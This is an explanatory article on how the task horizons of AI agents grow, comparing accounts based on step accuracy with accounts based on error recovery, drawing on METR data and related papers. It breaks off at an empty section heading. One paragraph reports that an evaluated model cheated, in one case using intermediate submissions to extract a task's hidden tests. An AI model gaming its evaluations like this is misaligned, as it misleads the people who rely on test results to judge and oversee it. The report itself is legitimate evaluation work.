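# Error recovery in AI agents and the growth of task horizons compared with closed-form deduction

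## Task horizons, step accuracy and the two kinds of task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI-testing nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It reports that the length of software tasks leading AI models could complete on their own with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. This growth needs explaining because even a small chance of a mistake at each step should make a mistake almost certain in a task with hundreds of steps. One explanation is that AI agents recover from errors by noticing and fixing them. How much of the growth recovery accounts for is disputed.

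The dispute is over whether the chance to see an error and try again lets the length of task a model can complete grow faster than its accuracy on single steps would predict. Suppose a model works through a logic problem in 100 steps, and a grader marks only the last line. If step 40 is wrong, the last line will be wrong too, unless a later error happens to cancel the first. Valid reasoning in steps 41 to 100 doesn't help, because it rests on a false result. The model gets no outside feedback as it works. When the same model is given a programming task, it writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, changes the faulty line and runs the program again. The finished program works even though the first attempt was wrong.

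The logic problem is an example of closed-form deduction, a reasoning task that states every premise at the start and gives the model no outside feedback until its answer is marked. A long calculation from given figures is another example. The model can still reread and revise its work, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. But rereading adds no outside information, and researchers disagree about whether it works well enough to count as a check.

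### Agents, feedback and errors

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as giving the model tools and managing the loop between the model and those tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold executes the command on a computer and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes its next action based on that output, and the loop repeats until the model submits its work or reaches its limit on time or text. One attempt at a task, from first action to last, is called a run.

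Environment feedback is any information that comes back from outside the model after an action, such as an error message, a test result or a changed screen. It doesn't have to be an explicit error report. If a program prints 12 rows when the task called for 50, the row count is feedback just as a crash would be, provided the model notices it. The final score doesn't count, because it arrives after the run ends, when the agent can no longer use it.

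Here, an error is a step that puts the work into a wrong state, whether or not the task later succeeds. A failure is a run that ends without completing the task. An agent recovers when it repairs an error before the error causes a failure, and its recovery rate is the share of errors it repairs in time.

Suppose an agent has to total a company's sales by region from a spreadsheet. It writes a script that looks for a column named "region", but the column is named "sales_region", so the script stops with a message that no such column exists. The agent lists the column names, corrects the script and gets the right totals. It made an error, but the run did not fail. Now suppose the script uses the correct column name, but the spreadsheet lists some sales twice. The script runs to the end, and the agent submits totals that look plausible but are wrong. This is a silent error, meaning one that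 produces no visible signal when the agent makes it. An agent that never looks for duplicates is in much the same position as the model at step 40 of its deduction.

### How errors compound

The simplest account of long tasks leaves recovery out altogether. Let p be the step accuracy, the chance that a model gets one step right given that everything before it was right. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and so on, which gives

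success over N steps = p^N

At a step accuracy of 99%, the 100-step deduction comes out right about 37% of the time. To find the number of steps at which success falls to one half, set p^N equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, so that N × ln(p) = ln(0.5). Dividing by ln(p) gives

step horizon = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for any success rate s, with ln(s) in place of ln(0.5). For s = 0.5, the step horizon is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show in a test of single steps, makes the horizon ten times as long. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is very nearly −(1 − p), so the step horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

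The derivation depends on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state, following an argument that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made in 2023. The first is that step accuracy is constant and independent, so step 90 is no harder than step 2, and a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at the next more likely. (Sinha and colleagues count a step as right if it correctly updates whatever state the model had reached, even a wrong one. If errors are independent, that definition and the one above give the same number.) The second is that the model never corrects itself, so a single error means failure. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration and note that real models can violate both.

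The argument over recovery is about the assumption that errors are never corrected. This looks at least plausible for closed-form deduction, but it is clearly false in some cases where an agent gets an error message, as the misnamed column shows. The remaining questions are how often agents repair their errors and which ones they repair.

### What a time horizon measures

METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it, not by the number of steps. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts its chance of success at 50%.

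To get there, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). Among the hardest is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. For 21 tasks nobody had a usable human time, and the researchers estimated one. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer's results, reduced to success or failure, went into a logistic regression:

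chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression gives each agent a value for β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and for h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h marks the 50% point. The same curve gives a horizon for 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

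A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. One of the paper's main authors explained this in a later commentary on METR's work, adding that agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people would. The human times are also those of people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Horizons measured on software also don't apply to every other kind of task. METR's follow-up work found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

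OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success was not near 50% on every task of about that length. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The simple p^N model doesn't fit this pattern well. If every failure came from random slips at one constant rate, tasks with the same number of steps would all have about the same success rate. Some of the fall in success with length must therefore come from differences between tasks, either in the number of steps per hour of human work or in how hard those steps are for the model.

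It is harder to say how much opportunity the tasks give agents to recover from errors. METR excludes jobs that are long only because they repeat, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem and the ability to repair errors should help. Kwa and colleagues, who also sorted a sample of failed runs by cause, list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main drivers of the growth. But METR also observes that agents are faster than people partly because they often write code in one go where a person would write it piece by piece, so a successful run on a long task is not by itself evidence that the agent recovered from an error.

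### Where time horizons stand

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and 143 days for 2024 models alone. With the larger task suite that METR (2026) released in January, the estimated long-run doubling time was 196 days.

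The models then began to exceed what the tests could reliably measure. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally because the test suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. The same month, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had reduced recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. In May, it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

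A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's task horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, which they detected more often than in any other public model they had run on the same scaffold. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. It was using feedback from the environment, but not to repair its errors.

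On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information for the main result, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure.

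The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ.

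Models seem to do worse on work that has no automatic check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Weak feedback may be part of the reason, since an agent designing an evaluation has no test that would show the design is bad, but the task also demands a kind of judgment that debugging does not. Faisal also reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam used company data to calculate horizons for real work, at 80% success, of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

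### Steps and hours

No fixed rate converts hours of human work into agent steps. If an hour corresponded to 60 steps, for example, a 12-hour time horizon would be a step horizon of 720, and by the formula above the agent would make about one error per thousand steps. At 600 steps per hour, the same time horizon would imply about one error per ten thousand steps. Difficulty also does not rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A doubling of the time horizon does not necessarily mean that the error rate has halved, and the trend alone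 is not enough to determine whether agents are making fewer errors or repairing more of them.

There are three competing views of the growth in task horizons. The most optimistic is that checking and retrying let horizons grow beyond what step accuracy alone would allow, because an agent that repairs most of its errors no longer has to avoid them. A simpler view is that better step accuracy explains the growth by itself, since even small gains near 100% greatly lengthen the step horizon. The pessimistic view is that errors cause further errors faster than agents repair them, so success on long tasks falls more steeply than p^N.

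## The view that checking and retrying lets horizons outgrow step accuracy

The optimistic view began as a reply to an argument against language models in general, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^N with tokens as the steps. Training can make e smaller, but if e is above zero, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. LeCun concluded that such models cannot be fixed to become factual, according to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on his keynote at MIT that July. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling the models doomed at a New York University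 seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it describes a real system only if the assumptions behind p^N hold, including the assumption that errors can't be repaired. LeCun has conceded part of this. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

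Whether LeCun's formula holds depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. The script with the misnamed column was wrong, but the agent could still fix it and reach a correct result. The formula holds if only errors beyond repair count as leaving the set, but e may then be far smaller than the rate at which the model makes mistakes. Counting every mistake makes e larger, but the formula is then wrong for any agent that repairs some of them.

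### Only unrepaired errors count

The reply is easy to put into numbers. Let e now be the chance of an error at each step, so that e = 1 − p, and let r be the recovery rate. A step ruins the run only if it introduces an error and the agent never repairs it, which has a chance of e × (1 − r). The chance of getting through N steps is therefore

success over N steps = (1 − e(1 − r))^N

Setting this to one half and using the same approximation as before gives

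step horizon ≈ 0.693 / (e(1 − r))

For an agent that makes an error at one step in a hundred, the step horizon is about 69 steps if it repairs nothing, 139 if it repairs half its errors and 693 if it repairs 90%. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors has about the same horizon as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Improving recovery extends the horizon more when the recovery rate is already high. Going from no recovery to 50% adds about 70 steps, while going from 90% to 95% adds about 700.

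This is a strong answer to the claim that long tasks are out of reach, but success still falls exponentially with task length, as in LeCun's curve. It falls more slowly because e(1 − r) replaces e.

### Why a constant recovery rate does not speed up growth

Discussions of recovery often confuse longer horizons with faster-growing ones. If two series of models have error rates that fall identically from year to year, but models in one series never repair an error while models in the other always repair 90% of them, the second series has a horizon ten times as long at every date. Both horizons still double at the same pace. A constant recovery rate multiplies the horizon without changing its growth rate, so horizons can outgrow step accuracy only if the recovery rate keeps rising.

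Taking logarithms of the formula splits any growth in the step horizon into an accuracy part and a recovery part:

doublings of the horizon = log₂(old e / new e) + log₂(old (1 − r) / new (1 − r))

If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the recovery rate rises from 50% to 75%, the step horizon grows from about 69 steps to about 277. It doubles once because the error rate halves, and again because the share of errors left unrecovered halves. If the recovery rate then stays at 75%, halving the error rate again only doubles the horizon.

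To keep doubling its horizon through error recovery, the agent must keep halving the share of errors it leaves unrepaired, so its recovery rate must rise from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5%, then to about 94%. A one-time improvement from no recovery to 90% adds 3.3 doublings. Horizon growth would appear to accelerate while recovery was improving, and then the acceleration would stop.

This puts a rough bound on how much recovery can explain. The time horizon doubled about 11.7 times from GPT-2 to o3. If an hour of human work always corresponded to the same number of steps, and step accuracy had not improved, the share of unrepaired errors would have had to fall by a factor of 3,300, which nobody proposes. Over three or four doublings, though, better recovery could account for most of the growth. Kwa and colleagues name both greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes as drivers of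 the trend, and these correspond loosely to step accuracy and recovery.

### Whether recovery can keep improving

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration that horizons can grow with step accuracy held fixed. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and supplied only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Their system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other, and discarded replies that were too long or wrongly formatted because these tended to come from confused reasoning. It completed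 the whole puzzle without a mistake.

Voting works here because wrong answers have to win repeatedly. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At a step accuracy of 99%, a wrong move wins the vote about once in 970,000 steps when k is 3, and about once in 96 million when k is 4. Increasing the margin k from 3 to 4 therefore raises the chance of an error-free solution from about 34% to about 99%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computing required rises only slightly faster than the task's length. In the recovery formula, this means the system can raise r by using more computing, and can keep doing so as tasks get longer.

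The conditions are demanding. The researchers supplied the plan, every step was tiny, and two answers could be compared by exact match. The right answer also had to be more likely than any wrong one, and errors had to differ from sample to sample. Errors did differ in this case. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times, though one move in the full puzzle still took 18 rounds. If samples share their mistakes, voting stops helping. In an example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), the error rate cannot fall below the correlation between samples times the error rate of one sample. With a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, that floor is 0.1%, and the horizon stops at about 693 steps however many votes the system takes.

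Voting also differs from the recovery that agents are supposed to have, because nothing outside the model responded to the moves. The result therefore supports checking every step but provides little evidence about how well an agent can use an error message. It even suggests that voting on each step would work for some closed-form tasks, if they can be cut into small enough steps.

Agents working with real feedback start with much lower recovery rates. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovers from 18.7% of erroneous steps, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents repaired 32.8% of their errors on web tasks without help. By the formula, those rates lengthen the step horizon by factors of only 1.2 and 1.5. Such low rates leave room for improvement, and *ReflectPO* also trains models on examples of recovery, so developers can try to raise r directly instead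 of waiting for it to improve with general ability.

But r need not rise as models become more accurate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three older models in which the weakest, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, and the strongest, with 94%, corrected only 16.7%. These figures measure intrinsic self-correction on whole questions, so they don't carry over directly to agents. If they did, the formula would give the stronger model a horizon 5.7 times as long because of its lower error rate, but its weaker recovery would reduce that factor by about 12%, to 5. A plausible reason for the weaker recovery is that a better model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes are harder to notice and fix.

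### What limits the gain

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, so its recovery rate cannot exceed the share of errors it notices. If one error in ten goes unnoticed, even perfect repairs can lengthen the horizon at most tenfold. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 59%. Those figures would cap the gain at about 11 times for the explicit errors and 2.4 times for the plausible ones.

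Checking more often will not remove this cap if the checks pass wrong work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten command-line agents almost always tried to verify their finished work. Many wrong results still passed, and the agents left many of the errors they detected unrepaired.

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) measured both stages in a commercial spreadsheet-editing system. After the main model saves a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for this task compares the results with the instructions. The check caught about 20% of wrong results, and the system fixed about 75% of those, for a recovery rate of 15%. If each step of a long task had that recovery rate, the step horizon would be only 1.18 times as long as without recovery. The estimate is rough because it rests on six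 rescued tasks out of 400. The company was also testing its own product.

In the same system, when the model that had produced the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Anchan and Sen model this kind of effect by multiplying the share of errors a checker would catch if it were fully independent by one minus its dependence on the worker, meaning the degree to which the two share blind spots. A checker that would catch 80% of errors if fully independent catches 40% at a dependence of 0.5. If the agent fixes everything the checker catches, the horizon gain drops from five times to about 1.7 times.

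Checks can also do damage, because they sometimes flag correct work, and the agent may then break it while trying to fix it. Dastidar's formula allows for this. Written in terms of errors, it becomes

new error rate = e × (1 − catch × fix) + (1 − e) × false alarm × breakage

Here "catch" is the chance that the check flags an error, "fix" the chance that the agent then repairs it, "false alarm" the chance that the check flags a correct step, and "breakage" the chance that the agent damages a step after a false alarm. With the measured catch and fix rates and a step accuracy of 99%, checking does more harm than good if it damages more than about 1.5 correct steps in a thousand. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is about 1.5 in ten thousand. As a model gets better, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to damage, so the check has to become more precise to remain useful. Dastidar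 observed no damage from false alarms, but the spreadsheet check had an exact recalculation to compare against.

The extra steps that repairs take are usually a smaller problem. If each error takes k extra steps to repair, and the agent is as likely to make an error on those steps as on any others, the horizon is multiplied by 1 − ek, where e is the error rate per step. *When to Intervene?* reports a median recovery time of two steps for each model it compared. At a 1% error rate, that would shorten the horizon by only 2%. The loss becomes serious when errors are frequent and repairs are long. At a 10% error rate and ten steps per repair, each repair introduces one new error on average, so the agent keeps making repairs instead of progressing.

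Retrying carries a further risk when actions affect something outside the agent's own files. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which such blind retries duplicated the original action in 53% of trials. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) separated checking from retrying in such situations. The ordinary agent succeeded about 58% of the time. An agent that checked whether the action had gone through, but never retried, reached about 80%, and one that checked first and retried only if necessary reached about 72%. The benefit came from checking, and adding retries brought no further improvement in that comparison.

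### Surviving an error and ending in a clean state

The recovery formula treats each error as either repaired or fatal. In practice, an agent can continue for some time in a wrong state and may or may not recover. Miranda proposes a model with two states, right and wrong, in which an agent in the wrong state has a chance m of returning to the right one at each step. In the long run, the chance of being in the right state settles at m/(e + m). With e at 0.01 and m at 0.1, that is 91%, no matter how long the task. As long as repairs are more likely than errors, the chance of success never falls to one half, so the step horizon is infinite. Miranda suggests testing whether such a model fits real success rates better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

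The two-state model assumes that every error can always be repaired. But agents can make errors they cannot repair, such as deleting files that have no backup, sending messages they cannot recall or using up their time. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that an infinite horizon is impossible if there is any chance of an unrecoverable error.

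Wang and colleagues add this possibility in a model with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability m (r in the paper), fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. The paper's values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 are illustrative, not measured. If m is 0.5, a run that starts clean has a 97% chance of being clean and a 3% chance of being contaminated after one step. After two steps, the chances are 95.6% clean, 4.3% contaminated and 0.15% failed. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

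| Chance of repair per step (m) | Share of errors repaired | Steps until half of runs have failed | Steps until half of runs are no longer clean | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44 | 23 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 153 | 132 | 64% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 268 | 248 | 77% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 476 | 456 | 87% | 84% |

An agent gets a new chance to repair an error at every step it spends in the contaminated state, so the recovery rate, the share of errors it eventually repairs, is m/(m + b) rather than the per-step repair chance m. A 50% repair chance per step gives a recovery rate of 91%. At that rate, the simple recovery formula gives a step horizon of 254, between the 248 and 268 in the table.

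A contaminated run still counts as surviving in the model, but if the agent submitted its work at that point, the work would be wrong. The figures for clean runs are therefore the relevant ones for tests that score the final result, as METR's do. Without recovery, half of runs survive past 44 steps, but the chance of a clean result drops to one half by step 23. With recovery, the relative difference between these two step counts nearly disappears, because runs do not stay contaminated for long.

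The last row of the table is the limit. A contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing at each step whatever the agent does, so m cannot exceed 0.95, and recovery can make the clean horizon at most about 20 times as long. To extend it further, the agent has to make fewer errors or make them less dangerous, for instance by keeping backups.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on recovery, but recovery does not stand out that much in their equation. With a repair chance of 0.25, half of runs fail within 153 steps. Doubling the repair chance raises that number to 268, halving the error rate raises it to 292, and halving the chance that a contaminated run fails raises it to 283. Improving recovery helps most when an agent rarely recovers, and beyond that point reducing errors helps at least as much.

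### A proposed law of recoverability

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, go further and propose that recovery follows a measurable regularity across models and methods. They define regret as the extra loss an agent suffers, from failed steps and the cost of its calls, compared with the best available way of recovering. They also compute an efficiency score, which is the success rate reduced according to how much text the agent used. Their law is

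regret ≈ (1 − efficiency score) / (1 − γ)

where γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. They set it to 0.9, so predicted regret is ten times the shortfall in efficiency. Predictions came within 5% of the observed values on four sets of tool-use tasks.

The law may not capture recovery. The paper's "recovery rate" is the success rate of whole runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Observed regret compares each method with the best one tested, so the best method should have a regret of zero, yet the lowest reported value is 1.87. The law also covers only a short range of steps, since with γ at 0.9, a step 22 places into a run counts for about a tenth as much as the first. The authors tested only models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They acknowledge that the law breaks down when retries use almost no resources, which is normal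 for an agent debugging code, and that it cannot describe how errors build up over long periods. The law therefore gives no estimate of how the recovery rate changes from one generation of models to the next, which the optimistic view depends on.

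## The view that better step accuracy explains the growth by itself

Task horizons could grow exponentially even if no model ever corrected an error. Halving the error rate doubles the step horizon, and near 100% accuracy, each halving takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. The table gives the step accuracy a model needs for four horizons if a single error makes the task fail.

| Step horizon | Step accuracy needed | Errors per 1,000 steps | Gain over the row above |
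|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.309% | 6.9 | |
| 200 | 99.654% | 3.5 | 0.345 points |
| 400 | 99.827% | 1.7 | 0.173 points |
| 800 | 99.913% | 0.9 | 0.087 points |

Sinha and colleagues write the general rule as p = 2^(−1/2^t), where p is step accuracy and t is the number of doublings from a horizon of one step. As t increases, the horizon, 2^t, grows exponentially while p approaches 1, so progress would seem to have almost stopped on a test of single steps. A fixed gain in accuracy also lengthens the horizon more when accuracy is already high. An extra 0.01 percentage points adds less than one step at 99% accuracy, but about 77 steps at 99.9%.

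METR's whole trend is reasonably consistent with this account. If one step corresponded to one second of human work, GPT-2's two-second horizon would imply a step accuracy of about 71%, and o3's 110 minutes would imply about 99.99%. That is a large but not absurd improvement for six years. However, the formula doesn't explain why error rates should keep halving at a steady pace. It shows that growth can be exponential without recovery, but not that recovery played no part.

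### Long calculations without outside feedback

Sinha and colleagues also tested how far models get with no environment feedback. They gave each model a dictionary that matched 100 common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then looked up and added the numbers for a list of words, with each word counting as one step. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model made a mistake while carrying out a plan it already had.

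In one version, the model received the list all at once and only its final total counted, which makes this a closed-form deduction. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. In these 2025 results, from models that are now several generations old, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If any error spoiled the total, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

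So a model can get through thousands of steps without outside feedback. But it may still correct some of its own errors, because the high scores came from models that write out their reasoning before answering and can recheck a sum along the way. When models had to answer immediately, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 failed on lists of more than six words. The error rates above therefore count only the errors left after any checking the model did itself.

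The task is also much more uniform than real work. In principle, a model could add many numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found a similar pattern. They also found that models were almost perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, but made errors when they had to keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy on isolated operations can therefore overstate step accuracy in a long task. When the words arrived one turn at a time, accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly through self-conditioning, the tendency of a model's earlier errors to cause new ones.

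### Coding agents that cannot run their code

Recovery should matter most in programming. But METR often sees agents write correct code in one attempt, and if they usually do, preventing them from running it should reduce their performance only slightly.

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects. They kept each agent's scaffold the same and changed only the agent's access to code execution. Two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, fixed 69.75% of the bugs on average when they could run code freely. When the researchers told them not to run tests and left out the software the projects needed, the agents fixed 68.5%. Between 54% and 66% of their attempts involved a single edit.

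If a long task were a chain of such bug fixes, those two success rates would make the horizon only about 5% longer with code execution than without it. The true effect could be larger, because Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction and ran tests anyway. When the researchers repeated half of its attempts with the test commands blocked, it fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 with free access. That difference would make the horizon about 15% longer with code execution. Neither difference was statistically significant, but samples of 100 bugs are too small to rule out a gap of a few points.

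Running code helped so little partly because the agents' own tests often passed bad fixes, which gave the agents no reason to look for an error. For the commercial agents, between 81% and 100% of failed attempts had passed the agent's tests before failing the official ones.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a similar result with a newer model and harder problems. On 45 SWE-bench tasks rated at an hour or more of human work, Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 when it could run commands and 34 when it could not. The test without commands was run only once, and 45 tasks are too few to detect a small effect. The model also wrote nearly twice as much reasoning when it couldn't run anything, which suggests that it compensated for the missing feedback by reasoning more before each edit. If so, these experiments show that agents can do such tasks without running code, but not how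 many errors they repair when they can run it.

Agents in both experiments could still search and read files, which is a form of environment feedback. The bugs also come from public projects, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training, which would make their first drafts unusually good.

Results on other tasks seem to fit the accuracy view less well. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared agents with single-turn answers on an exam in office software. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8%, which was 32.6 points above the same model answering in one turn, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 gained 16.4 points. The agents also had more tools and a different scaffold, so feedback can't explain the whole gain. Almost all of their code ran without crashing, but they still lost many points on details such as style names and chart layouts, which can be wrong without producing an error message.

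### Ord's constant-hazard model

METR's time horizon data record only whether agents succeeded or failed on tasks of known length, not how many errors they made. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model with one parameter per agent fits these data about as well as METR's own curve, which uses two.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed the model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord assumes that this rate stays the same throughout a task, with length measured in minutes of human work. The chance of success on a task of t minutes is then

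chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the time horizon. This is p^N with minutes in place of steps, and h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the agent has to succeed at all of them. It doesn't matter whether one divides an hour's work into six parts or sixty, as long as the chance of success depends only on the total time.

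The model predicts how horizons at different success rates relate to one another. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × h

or about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the prediction is 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues measured 15, which Ord considers within the margin of error. Across METR's models, however, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, not three, so the data seem to depart from the model in a consistent direction. Ord compared the two curves for six agents by eye and judged the exponential better for some and worse for others. He ran no formal test, and he later changed his mind about the constant rate, after an analysis with a more flexible curve called a Weibull.

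A wider gap than predicted between the 50% and 80% horizons can still be consistent with the model, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate on each kind. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 72 minutes and its 80% horizon about 18.5 minutes, a ratio of roughly one quarter, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hazard rate appears to fall with task length because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier kind. Ord makes this point in a footnote. Such differences in difficulty may also help explain why GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others.

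Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days in the figures that Ord cites. If horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard rate must have fallen by that factor at every point in a task, whether or not it is constant within the task. Under this model, progress consists of halving the hazard rate about every seven months.

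Under a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 50 seconds. At a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would take about four years to reach an hour.

Ord also infers that if failing any part of a task fails the whole, agents are presumably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He contrasts agents with the people who attempted METR's tasks, whose success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would reduce that rate to about 6% by 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord notes that the human data also combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

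### Why success rates cannot separate accuracy from recovery

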